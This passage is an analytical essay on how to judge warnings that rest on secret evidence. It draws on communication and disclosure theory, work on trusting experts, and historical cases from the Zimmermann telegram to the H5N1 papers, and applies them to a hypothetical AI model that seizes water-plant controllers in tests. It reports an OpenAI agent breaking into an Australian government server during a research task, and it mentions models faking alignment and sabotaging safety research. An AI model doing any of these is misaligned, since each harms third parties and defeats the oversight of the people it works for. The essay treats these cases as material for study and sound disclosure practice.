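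A smaller bias allows more messages. For *N* distinguishable messages, *b* must be less than 1/[2*N*(*N* − 1)]. Three messages need a bias below about 0.083, so a team with a bias of 0.1 can use only two. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven. Crawford and Sobel also show, under further assumptions, that if the two sides use the most detailed set of messages available, the listener does better as their preferences become more alike. Before the speaker learns the facts, both sides expect to do better with that set than with any coarser one. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such sets of messages exist and gave a correct proof of the same theorem.

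Even two coarse words are useful. In the example, the operator's average squared error is about 0.083 with no message and about 0.031 when the team can say "mild" or "severe". "Mild" is the more informative word because it covers only 30% of the scale, while "severe" covers the other 70%. So when a team that leans towards alarm says that something is minor, the operator can take that fairly literally, but its alarms are vaguer. The opposite is true of a sales department, whose reassurances cover a wide range of cases and whose rare admission of a fault is informative.

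All this assumes that the operator knows the bias, but a real operator has to guess it. The safety team may need dangerous findings to justify its budget. The company wants to sell the model, which should make it reluctant to announce a danger, but it may not mind a frightening story that advertises the model's capabilities. It may also want to be able to say later that it warned everybody. Because some of these motives encourage warnings and others discourage them, the operator should work out what each person in the chain would gain from a false warning before deciding whether this one goes against the caller's interests.

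### What silence reveals

Someone who holds evidence that would settle the question may decline to produce it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theory about communication into two classes. In the first, which follows Crawford and Sobel, messages cannot be verified. In the second, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in separate papers in 1981, people can prove what they know, and they may withhold information but cannot lie about it.

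Grossman and Milgrom argued that when people can prove what they know at no cost, they cannot hide it for long by staying silent. Suppose five AI developers have models that score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a safety test, and each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If all five stay silent, customers assume each model scored the average, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 publish. The remaining scores average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes. The last two average 30, so the developer with 40 publishes as well. Only the developer with 20 is still silent, and customers can infer its score.

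The same reasoning counts against anyone who gives a warning without showing evidence. People who give a warning want to be believed, so they would show strong evidence if they could. The operator may therefore conclude that the water-plant team's evidence is poor.

That conclusion would be unfair to the team, because the argument holds only if disclosure is harmless, and publishing the transcripts would put real plants at risk. In economics, Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, studies a commercial version of this problem. He calls information proprietary if disclosing it could change a firm's future earnings, and offers a theory of why managers disclose only some of what they know. When disclosure can do harm, people may withhold information only because they think the harm would be too great.

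People may also stay silent when disclosure is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. One answer is that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has the information at all. Suppose a quarter of AI developers never ran a safety test, and the others have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. A silent developer may have a bad result or no result. If customers assume that every silent developer would score 33, those with lower scores keep quiet. Half of the silent developers are then untested and would have averaged 50, and the other half averaged about 17, so the customers' guess of 33 is correct on average. Neither customers nor developers have a reason to change, and the scores below 33 stay hidden.

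Warnings have the same weakness. A holder whose evidence would look weak if shown can claim that it is secret, and the recipient cannot tell that holder from one whose evidence really is dangerous to show. The operator can narrow the possibilities by asking whether recordings exist, who made them, and whether someone with suitable clearance could read them. A cleared reader would not spread the attack, so showing them the transcripts would do little harm. If the company admits that it has recordings but still refuses to let any outsider see them, it loses most of its excuse, and Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning applies again almost fully.

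The operator can also learn from the absence of a warning. If the operator knows that the careful team is testing models against water plants and gets no call, its 2% estimate should fall to about 0.2%, since the team would have warned of nine in ten real dangers. But if the operator does not know whether anyone is running such tests, it can learn very little from the silence.

### When a costly act makes a warning credible

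A liar can give a warning as easily as an honest person can. Making a sacrifice to back the warning can distinguish them, but only if someone who believes the warning would make that sacrifice and someone who doesn't would refuse. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) provides the usual example. If able workers find a degree easier to earn than other workers do, employers can treat the degree as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

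In the water-plant case, suppose the company delays its own model for two months and loses $60 million in sales. A company that believed its model could help someone poison a town might accept that loss to avoid far greater liability, but a company seeking publicity worth perhaps $5 million would not. If publicity-seeking accounts for 40 of the 45 percentage points in the jumpy team's false-warning rate, the delay removes those 40 points. The operator's belief then rises from 4% to 27%, even though the operator has learned nothing new about the transcripts. This assumes that a sincere company would always accept the delay.

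The sacrifice need not benefit anybody. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik (2005) describes earlier work by Austen-Smith and Banks on how burning money in public can widen the range of what a speaker can communicate. Kartik proved their conjecture that the possible outcomes return smoothly to those of cheap talk as the limit on how much a speaker can burn falls towards zero. A token sacrifice should therefore do little to convince the operator.

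The expense of acting on a warning doesn't make the warning more credible if only the recipient pays it. When the company asks the operator to disconnect the controllers and run the pumps by hand, the operator pays for the staff, and the company could make the same request at no cost to itself if it had found nothing. Delaying the model is also weak evidence of a risk if the model was late anyway, and the operator may be unable to tell whether it was.

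The holder can instead agree to pay if the warning proves false. The company could promise to reimburse the operator if the manufacturer examines the controller and finds no fault. An honest and competent company would expect to pay little, while a dishonest one would expect to pay the whole bill. This works for a fault that the manufacturer can confirm within a month, but it works badly for a prediction that criminals will attack this year. If the operator disconnects the controllers and no attack follows, the warning may have been false or the precaution may have worked.

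Even a large sacrifice shows only that the person giving the warning is sincere. An engineer who resigns over a danger has probably not made it up, but she may have resigned because she misread the scoring script. The false-warning rate includes both lies and honest mistakes. If the team would honestly report a danger in 5% of the cases where none exists, no sacrifice can raise the likelihood ratio above 20. The United States staked its reputation on its claims about Iraq's weapons before the Security Council, and many of the officials involved believed those claims, which turned out to be wrong.

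### Whether secrecy itself should impress anyone

Some recipients find a claim more credible because it is secret. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested this with three experiments on American foreign policy. The heuristic is the rule of thumb that secret information is good information.

In the first experiment, researchers recruited 97 Americans online, according to *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a press account of the research. The participants played State Department advisers and decided whether the United States should support each of four foreign politicians. They all read the same two facts about each politician, one favourable and one unfavourable. The researchers told some participants that the unfavourable fact had been classified and the favourable one was public, and told the others the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, support averaged 2.53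 when the unfavourable fact was described as classified and 3.01 when the favourable one was.

In the second experiment, 56 students at the University of Colorado read two real policy papers from 1995 about a sale of fighter jets from Belarus to Peru. According to the Lowy Institute's summary, the State Department argued for intervening to block the sale and the National Security Council argued against doing so. The researchers varied which paper they described as formerly classified. Students who thought the Council's paper had been secret rated its quality at 8 out of 11 on average, compared with 6.89 among those who thought it had always been public.

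The third experiment used a real Council memo from 1978 about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) quotes the researchers' finding that participants who thought the memo had been secret rated it more useful, important and accurate, and judged the Council's decisions wiser. People may approve of a policy partly because officials based it on something secret. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports average quality ratings from the research of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on the 11-point scale, a gap of about half a point.

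These are modest effects in small samples of students and online volunteers, who had little other information to judge by. They do not show that an experienced official would respond the same way, and the response is not obviously a mistake. Several readers of Schneier's post objected that officials write more frankly when they do not expect publication, and that someone writing a secret paper can use secret sources as well as every public one. Richey lists similar reasons from the paper, including that secret information is sometimes better. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the labels were unrelated to quality in the laboratory, but they might be related to it elsewhere.

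A larger gap between the experiments and the operator's problem is that the participants read the information itself, whereas the operator has only the label. Participants could see what the politician had done or what the memo argued, and the label added a little to that. Nobody in these experiments judged a warning whose basis remained hidden, so the half point or full point on an 11-point scale does not measure how much the operator will be swayed.

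Other research suggests that the effect of secrecy depends on the circumstances. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) analyses two survey experiments on nationally representative samples and argues that disclosures from unnamed officials can increase support for military force, because people infer that the policy is succeeding. In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, respondents generally disliked secret talks between governments. They were more accepting when the government said it was protecting sensitive information or improving the chance of a deal, and less accepting when it wanted to avoid criticism at home. PsyPost's *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines* reports that readers divide along political lines when a headline claims that somebody has tried to censor it.

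The operator should consider secrecy only so far as it changes one of the two probabilities in the ratio. Access to the model gives the team a better chance of finding a real danger, which raises the probability of a warning if the risk is real. But secrecy also keeps out critics and makes a bluff harder to expose, which raises the probability of a warning if the risk is not real. The second effect can easily be larger, because the first probability cannot rise above 1, while an increase in the second from 5% to 10% by itself halves the ratio.

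Recipients still have trouble judging how far to believe secret evidence after they are allowed to see it. *Daniel Ellsberg on Secrets*, a post on a computer security blog, reprints a passage from Ellsberg's memoir about advice he gave Henry Kissinger in 1968. Ellsberg was an analyst at the RAND Corporation who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, and Kissinger was about to receive many special clearances. Ellsberg told him that he would first be exhilarated by the new information and then feel like a fool for having written about these subjects without it. After about two weeks, he would start to think that everyone without the clearances was a fool. Only after two or three years would he notice how much the secret material left out and how often it was wrong.

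By then, Ellsberg warned, Kissinger would have trouble learning from anyone without clearance. He would listen to an expert and wonder, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Asking this is so tiring that people give it up and stop listening. They also have to conceal what they know, so they start trying to manage the expert. Ellsberg said he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

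This is one man's recollection of a conversation, and it does not measure how common the effect is. But the mechanism is believable, and it matters for a chief executive or official who has just read the water-plant transcripts. The official can answer Ellsberg's question without revealing the secret by asking an uncleared engineer what would happen if an intruder controlled the dosing pumps. The engineer might point out that a separate mechanical valve limits the chlorine. Nothing in the transcripts would make that less true, and the people who had read them might never have mentioned it.

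### Relying on evidence that others hold

The operator's position is more ordinary than it seems. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that most of what educated people believe rests on evidence they do not have. Suppose an expert has good reasons for a claim after years of study. A layperson has not done that work and perhaps could not follow it, but has good reasons to think the expert has done it. Hardwig holds that the layperson then has good reasons to believe the claim, even though none of them is evidence for it in the usual sense. Rejecting this step means calling nearly everybody irrational, including scientists. One of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have made the measurement alone. He concludes that deferring to an expert is sometimes more rational than thinking the matter through oneself.

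If Hardwig is right, Sagar was too quick to say that citizens cannot have good reason to trust people whose information they cannot see. But the difficulty then lies in the layperson's reasons for thinking that the expert has good reasons. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig specified that these must be reasons to believe the expert is truthful, competent and conscientious, and knows the limits of their own competence. In open science, readers can take some comfort in knowing that rivals are free to attack the work, although Hardwig thought that scientists repeat one another's experiments too rarely for such scrutiny to replace trust. When evidence is restricted, rivals cannot attack it at all, so more depends on the character of the people who hold it.

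Alvin Goldman thought that laypeople need not trust experts blindly, even when the experts disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) he described five kinds of evidence they can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the judgement of people who assess expertise (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. If the controllers' manufacturer tells the operator that the attack is impossible, the operator has two experts who disagree, one of whom has hidden the evidence.

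Comparing arguments is the test that suffers most when only one side has the transcripts. Goldman accepted that novices often cannot judge an expert's technical premises, but suggested that they can still notice which expert answers the other's objections. Here, the manufacturer cannot rebut a result it has not seen, and the team can meet any objection by saying that the transcripts deal with it, so winning the debate proves very little. The operator can still judge the team's description of its test and ask what result would have led the team not to warn. If the team has no answer, its false-warning rate is probably high.

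The operator can still judge the team's credentials fairly well when the evidence is secret. It can find out whether anyone on the team has worked with industrial controllers, and ask people in the trade what they think of the team. This is evidence of how the team usually performs, but a skilled team can still make a mistake in a particular test. The operator can also look at the team's interests, which deserve more weight than they would in an open dispute because a biased expert has more freedom when nobody can check the work. The manufacturer has an interest too, since a fault would cost it money.

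Goldman put particular hope in track records. A novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculations but can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. Warnings based on hidden evidence often cannot be checked so easily, because the outcome is also secret or because a precaution changed it. For these warnings, the test works only if someone has kept a proper record of earlier ones.

The agreement of other experts needs the most care. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word. An expert who has not seen the transcripts can tell the operator that such an attack is plausible, which affects the prior probability, but cannot confirm that it happened. A second reader who has seen the transcripts and is free to disagree would help. Suppose she would endorse 90% of the careful team's correct warnings and only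 30% of its false ones. Her agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of 3 and raise the operator's confidence in the warning from 27% to 52%. Agreement from a deputy who signs whatever the team leader signs would leave that confidence at 27%.

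## Deciding what can be released

The careful team's warning left the operator 27% confident, because the operator had only the team's word to go on. The team can raise that figure by showing some of its evidence without publishing whole transcripts. Each transcript contains many separate facts, and most of them would be no use to an attacker.

### Sorting the facts

The team starts by writing each fact on its own line. For each fact, it then asks who would learn something useful that they couldn't easily find elsewhere. A command printed in the manufacturer's public manual is not a secret just because it also appears in a transcript. The team also asks how much the fact would help the recipient judge the warning. Even a vivid detail adds very little if a liar could have invented it and nobody could check it.

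| Fact | Use to an attacker | Use to the operator | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model took control in 12 of 40 runs | Slight | Great | Publish the figures |
| What counted as control, and how the replica differed from a real plant | Slight | Great | Publish in full |
| The make of controller | Some, because it shows where to look | Great, because it shows whether the plant is exposed | Tell the manufacturer and the plants now, and the public after the repair |
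| How the attack works | Great | Some | Give operators a gist |
| The exact commands | Great | Almost none | Give them to the manufacturer and redact them from other copies |

The team writes a gist in its own words, so it can leave out anything dangerous, but it can also slant the summary without anyone noticing. A redacted transcript keeps the original wording around the gaps, which makes slanting harder, but a skilled reader may guess a missing word from its length and the words around it. Aggregate figures such as "12 of 40" usually reveal little unless the numbers are very small, as in "one of the two plants in the county", which nearly identifies the plant.

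A delayed release needs to be tied to a date or an event, such as the manufacturer issuing its repair, because otherwise the delay tends to become permanent.

Sometimes the team can keep its own evidence hidden and point to something public instead. If an engineer has already published a fault in the same make of controller, the team can send the operator that article. This raises the operator's prior probability of the danger, so the same warning is more convincing. The article has to concern the same danger, because one about a fault in the controller's display screen would make the operator more nervous without supporting the warning.

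Individually harmless facts can be dangerous in combination, so the team should read the whole package before sending it. They could give it to an engineer who has not seen the transcripts and ask them to try to reconstruct the attack within two days. If the engineer succeeds, the team has to remove something from the package.

### Whom to tell first

The manufacturer and the operators should usually be told before the public. The manufacturer can repair the controller and the operators can disconnect it, and everyone else is safer if they do so before the news gets out. They also need more detail than the public does.

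OpenAI failed to do this in 2026. In June, one of its AI agents, asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the Australian government released that November. OpenAI's security staff had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, and they told Services Australia on 10 September.

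The email was quite good. In it, OpenAI explained that the model could make the server carry out instructions without a password, listed what the model had read, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI sent it at 2.42 am to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's staff saw it the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it for 34 days after OpenAI had the incident on file.

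None of the usual reasons for withholding evidence applies to that delay. Services Australia ran the server, so telling it about the flaw would not have helped anyone attack it. OpenAI may have needed time to work out what its agent had done, but it could have sent a provisional notice in August and the details later. The harm seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angry mainly about the late notice. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, he said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch".

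On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, and the Australian case was not among them. Tom's Hardware suggests this is because OpenAI's new disclosure rules put cases affecting a third party on a slower track. Delaying publication makes sense, because the third party may need time to repair the flaw, but that doesn't justify being slow to tell the third party.

The government was slow too, taking nine days to get the news from the inbox to the prime minister's office. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September. A holder in OpenAI's position should telephone a named person who can act, and treat the notice as undelivered until that person replies. It should also tell that person when it intends to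 publish. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, and an agency with an embarrassing flaw may prefer to wait a long time.

### The Zimmermann telegram

The most successful release of secret evidence in the First World War depended on finding a second copy. In January 1917 Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the war, and offering support in retaking Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Room 40, the British codebreaking office, intercepted the telegram and read most of it.

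Britain badly wanted the Americans to see the telegram. But publication could have revealed Room 40 to the Germans, as *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in a journal of the US National Security Agency, explains. It could also have revealed to the Americans that Britain was reading their diplomatic messages, since Germany had sent the telegram over an American diplomatic line. The British text still had gaps, which might have made the Americans doubt it.

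The German embassy in Washington had forwarded the telegram to Mexico City in an older code that Room 40 could read almost completely. The British bribed a contact in the Mexican telegraph office to get this copy, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*. They were prepared to lose the older code if necessary. The forwarded copy had a new date and heading, so anyone investigating the leak would look in Mexico.

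It also gave the Americans something to check. Britain had an obvious motive to forge such a telegram, so its word alone would have been weak evidence. The US government obtained the coded message from the telegraph company Western Union's Washington office, and an American official in London deciphered it with keys from Room 40. Britain could hardly have invented a key that turned an existing telegram into sensible German.

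Berlin's investigators wrongly blamed a traitor. The published text was dated 19 January, when the embassy forwarded it, rather than 16 January, when Berlin sent it, and they took this as a sign that the Americans did not have the newer code. The text also had no gaps, even in "Arizona", which took four code groups, so they thought codebreaking improbable.

The United States declared war little more than a month after the Associated Press published the telegram. According to the article, German submarine attacks would probably have brought the country in eventually, so the telegram hastened the decision but may not have caused it. Britain was also lucky that Zimmermann admitted writing the telegram, since a holder of evidence cannot count on a confession.

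### The missile photographs

In October 1962 American analysts found Soviet missile sites in photographs that a U-2 spy plane had taken over Cuba. President Kennedy's government kept the discovery secret for a week while it chose a response. It planned to tell the British about twelve hours before Kennedy announced it, the French and Germans about four hours after the British, and the Canadians after that. Sherman Kent took copies of the photographs to Paris, and *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (Kent, 1972) describes how the United States showed them to its allies.

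The heads of government hardly needed the pictures. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, looked at them for a few seconds. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, at first said he needed no evidence, because Kennedy would not have sent a man as eminent as Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, to misinform him. People who had to convince others wanted much more evidence. Macmillan's private secretary worried about how the public would take a strong statement without proof, and British newspapers recalled earlier American intelligence failures. So on 23 October an American official in London gave the press and television copies of the pictures without the exact locations. He was told to call the sites typical and not to say how many there were.

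In Paris the rules were stricter. Journalists could look at selected pictures inside the embassy but not reproduce them, and Kent cut the place names and numbers off the pictures. On the morning of the briefing he learned that the London papers already had the whole set. A Paris paper had printed one picture that he was not allowed to show. The embassy gave up and released four photographs. Two offices releasing the same evidence need one set of rules, because whatever the looser rules release becomes public everywhere.

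The most famous showing was at the United Nations. A memo published by the National Security Archive (2022) records that a meeting on 23 October let the CIA director decide on disclosure of the photographs, and that he sent staff to New York to help Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador. Two of the people who carried pictures there describe the work in the CIA's *Statement of (Sanitized) Who Accompanied (Sanitized) to the United Nations* (1962). One covered the secret codewords with masking tape in about ten minutes, and later removed some arrows pointing to a site officials were not sure about. The Americans briefed Latin American ambassadors privately, and briefed 60 or 70 people from non-aligned countries a few hours before Stevenson spoke.

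On 25 October Stevenson told the Security Council that he would show part of the evidence. The speech, republished as Stevenson (2019), *Do you Ambassador Zorin deny that the USSR has placed ... missiles*, describes three pictures of one area. The first, from late August, showed empty countryside. The second, taken in the week before the speech, showed a few tents and vehicles, and the third, taken twenty-four hours later, showed missile trailers and launching equipment. Stevenson named the area and showed it on a map, although the copies released in London two days earlier had left out the locations. He offered delegates a closer look afterwards, with an aide to explain, and challenged the Soviet Union to ask Cuba to admit a UN team to the sites.

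Valerian Zorin, the Soviet ambassador, refused to look. Time's *United Nations* reports that he brought up questionable photographs Stevenson had shown the previous year, before the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and said nobody would believe a man who had lied once.

The pictures may not have proved much to anyone else. One of the CIA's couriers thought they were so clear that viewers needed no training. Kent, who had more experience of such evidence, disagreed. Viewers could recognise an airfield, but he thought they had to take almost everything about the missile sites on trust, including their location in Cuba. He quotes Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who saw what looked like a field cleared for a farm or the basement of a house. French newspaper readers had even less to go on, because their papers printed an embassy employee's snapshots of pictures taped to the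 floor.

Even so, the release provided some evidence for the American claims. Interpreters at the British Air Ministry had a chance to study the pictures closely, and an ally might have exposed a forgery. The offer of a UN visit also supported the claims, though only weakly if Stevenson expected a refusal. André Fontaine, a journalist at *Le Monde* who had questioned the claims in print, told Kent before seeing any evidence from him that he believed them because Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, had publicly complained about American aircraft over Cuba. This public remark by an opponent made the photographs credible without the Americans having to reveal secrets such as how high the aircraft flew, which Kent refused to tell Fontaine.

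### The warning about a staged attack in Ukraine

On 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the US government released a conclusion but almost none of the evidence for it. Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, said that Russia was planning to fake an attack by Ukrainian forces as a pretext for invasion. According to the State Department's transcript (2022), one option was a propaganda video with false explosions and corpses. Michigan Public's *U.S. says Russia is planning a staged attack in Ukraine* (2022) reports him saying that officials had declassified the information in the hope of deterring Russia from carrying out the plan.

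Associated Press reporter Matt Lee asked for the evidence. Price replied that he had "just delivered" it and asked whether Lee would like a printout of the briefing, according to Axios' *AP reporter confronts Biden spokesperson over Russia allegations* (2022). Mediaite's *Reporter GRILLS State Department Spox on Russia Claims* reports that Lee had also asked whether the Russians had done this or only might. The Washington Examiner reports that Lee mentioned the claims about Iraq's weapons.

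Lee was right that declassifying a claim changes who may hear it but doesn't make it better supported. Price had given a gist with a few vivid details, none of which a reporter could check, so Lee had only a warning. After Iraq, he also had reason to fear that many such warnings were false.

Price may still have had good reason to hold back. If only a few Russians knew about the video, almost any supporting detail could have pointed to an informant or an intercepted conversation. But he could have said how confident the agencies were and whether they had more than one source, if that was safe, and admitted that he could not show the rest. Instead, he told a reporter that the assertion was itself the evidence, which made an honest refusal look like a bluff.

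The Russian planners already knew whether the story was true, so Price could try to deter them without proving anything. But the disclosure also told them that their plan, if there was one, had leaked. The public needed evidence for the story and got very little, though people could at least look at commercial satellite photographs of Russian troops near the border for signs that Russia was preparing to invade. The invasion on 24 February confirmed the warning of an invasion, but it did not show whether anyone had planned the video, or whether publicity had stopped it.

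### The influenza papers and information hazards

In the influenza case, the evidence of the danger might also have helped others create it. Two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among people. Until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt in this way. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Board members explained in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (Berns, Casadevall and others, 2012) that they found the potential harm unusually great and thought it outweighed the benefits of full publication.

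Some of the research was already public by then. Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish* notes that Fouchier had described it at a conference in September and then to journalists. Redaction could hide the methods and the list of mutations, but not the fact that such a virus was possible.

In March 2012 the board changed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. By then both teams had revised their papers, and the majority now thought that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. It also saw more benefit in publication. Laboratories that monitor flu in birds might watch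 for the mutations, and other countries might cooperate less if the United States seemed to be withholding useful health information.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse it. They doubted that surveillance was fast enough to benefit much from the data soon, and feared that laboratories would watch for the mutations it described and miss more important ones in nature. Events cannot easily settle the disagreement, because most years would pass without an attack whichever side was right.

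Both sides agreed that the government lacked a secure and lawful way to give such details only to the scientists who needed them. Without one, redacting the papers would have kept details of the mutations from the laboratories most likely to use them for protection. A holder should therefore confirm that a private channel exists before choosing redaction. Other governments may have their own rules. When the US National Institutes of Health accepted the board's new advice in April, the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his paper, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). Both papers appeared later that year.

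The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011, distinguished several types. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can be dangerous. A general idea can also be dangerous without any details, as can drawing attention to something already public. The mutations in the flu papers were data, while the news that H5N1 could spread between ferrets was an idea. The request for redaction probably drew attention to both.

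The objection to this notion is that it can excuse almost any secrecy. Nearly every useful fact could help somebody do harm, so someone who wants to withhold information can always find a hazard. That person usually judges the hazard alone, and the people who would have benefited from the information seldom complain because they don't know what they have missed. This is a fair criticism of how people can use the idea, but the hazards can still be real. All 18 voting members of the biosecurity board thought that a complete recipe for a deadly airborne virus would need further consideration before release.

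The best protection against the excuse is to make the holder explain who would misuse the fact, what they could do with it that they cannot do now, and when it will stop being dangerous. NSABB's standard partly does this by favouring unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk. But it also allows withholding where the risks of misuse are so great that no benefit could justify them, and a determined holder could use that exception to withhold a good deal. Dangerous ideas are a harder problem than dangerous data, because the holder may be unable to describe the hazard without creating it.

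### True facts that mislead

A holder can follow all these steps, release only true facts and still deceive people. After the American official deciphered the Zimmermann telegram in London, President Wilson could truthfully say that he had obtained both the telegram and the deciphered text from his own people. This answered opponents of the war who suspected a British or French forgery. But Britain had found the telegram, brought it to the Americans and supplied the keys, and listeners who didn't know this could not properly judge whether it was forged. Because the telegram was genuine, they were misled only about its origin, though the same statement would have protected a forgery from suspicion just as well.

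Choosing which results to publish can mislead even more. Suppose the water-plant team had built five replicas and run the model 40 times on each. On one replica the model took control 12 times, and on the other four it never came close. If the team publishes only "12 of 40", an operator who assumes there was one replica will use the likelihood ratio of 8 and raise their estimate from 2% to 14%.

The operator should allow for the possibility that the team chose its best result. If the danger is not real, each replica has a 10% chance of giving such a strong result anyway. Assuming that the replicas err independently, the chance that at least one of the five does so is

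1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

If the danger is real, at least one strong result is almost certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1/0.41, or 2.4, and the operator should raise its estimate of the danger's probability only to about 5%.

The full record would be worse for the warning. Each of the four failures has a 20% chance if the danger is real and a 90% chance if it is not, so the ratio for one success and four failures is

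(0.8 × 0.2⁴) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9⁴) ≈ 0.02

That would lower the operator's estimate from 2% to about 0.04%. The "12 of 40" figure was accurate, but the omitted results would have reversed the conclusion. A company that wanted to reassure people could mislead them in the other direction by publishing only the transcripts of the 28 runs in which the model failed.

To prevent this, the team should say how many tests it ran, how it chose the results it released, and whether anything it is keeping back counts against the warning. It can then ask whether a recipient who later saw everything would change their estimate much. If so, the team has to release another fact or weaken its claim. Removing the arrows from the doubtful site in Cuba was fair by this standard, because it made the American case smaller and left the other sites as well supported as before.

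Sometimes a fact needed to correct a misleading impression is itself too dangerous to release. If the attack worked only because the replica had a rare and secret weakness, the team cannot describe the weakness, but it can say that the result may not apply to most plants. An outside reviewer can check that the redactions have not changed the conclusion, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tests for this. A hash commitment, a short code published at the start, can later show whether the team altered the hidden part. But a commitment that covers only the replica where the attack worked would not reveal the other four, so the team has to include every result in it.

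## Having independent reviewers examine the evidence

The AI company will not send its transcripts to the plant operator, but it can let someone else read them on the operator's behalf. Suppose it invites an engineer who has worked on industrial controllers for twenty years and has no ties to the company or the manufacturer. She reads the material, questions the team and tells the operator whether she thinks the danger is real. Similarly, courts sometimes appoint special advocates, lawyers who may see secret evidence withheld from the person whose interests they represent.

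After the team's warning, the operator put the danger at 27%, or odds of 18 to 49. Suppose that an engineer who sees everything would confirm 80% of real dangers and 10% of unreal ones. Her confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 8:

18/49 × 8 = 144/49, a probability of 75%

Now suppose the company selects what she reads. It gives her the memo and the 12 successful runs, but leaves out the 28 failures, the scoring script and the replica's drawings. She would still confirm 80% of real dangers, but she might also confirm 60% of unreal ones, because she never sees what would have made her doubt them. The ratio falls to 80/60, or 4/3:

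18/49 × 4/3 = 24/49, a probability of 33%

A reviewer's refusal to confirm the danger is also weaker evidence if the company selected what she saw. In that case, the operator's estimate should fall from 27% to 16%, rather than to 8% as it should if she had seen everything.

The 10% and 60% figures must apply to dangers the team has already falsely warned about. Both would be higher for an engineer who trained with the team and shares its assumptions.

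### What a reviewer needs

The engineer must be competent enough to find a mistake. An ordinary auditor could confirm that the transcripts exist and are unaltered, but probably couldn't tell whether the simulated controller behaves like a real one. Reviewing evidence about AI takes unusual skills. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a statement by the developer of the Claude models, asks for people who understand how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims.

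The reviewer also has to be the one who chooses what she reads. The company can give her a list of every run and every replica to pick from. She should be able to talk to staff without their managers present, since the person who knows about a failed replica may not be the one the company would send to meet her.

She needs to be free to publish a disagreement. Otherwise the company could secretly hire three such engineers and tell the operator only about one who agrees with it, just as the team could publish only the best of its five replicas. In that case, if the engineers' mistakes are independent, the likelihood ratio drops from 8 to about 3.7, and the operator's probability should rise only to 57%, not 75%. The operator can guard against this by asking the company to announce each reviewer before the work starts.

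Finally, the reviewer's income should not depend on her verdict. If she hopes for another contract, she has a reason to agree with the client, and no one can tell from her report how much that influenced her. METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It does accept model access and free use of the models from the companies it assesses.

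### METR's first review of Anthropic

Between August 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic twice let METR examine its case that its models posed little risk of sabotage. Anthropic defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as quietly undermining safety research. Anthropic was offering reassurance, whereas the water-plant team is giving a warning, so the error to worry about was a reviewer confirming that a dangerous model was safe.

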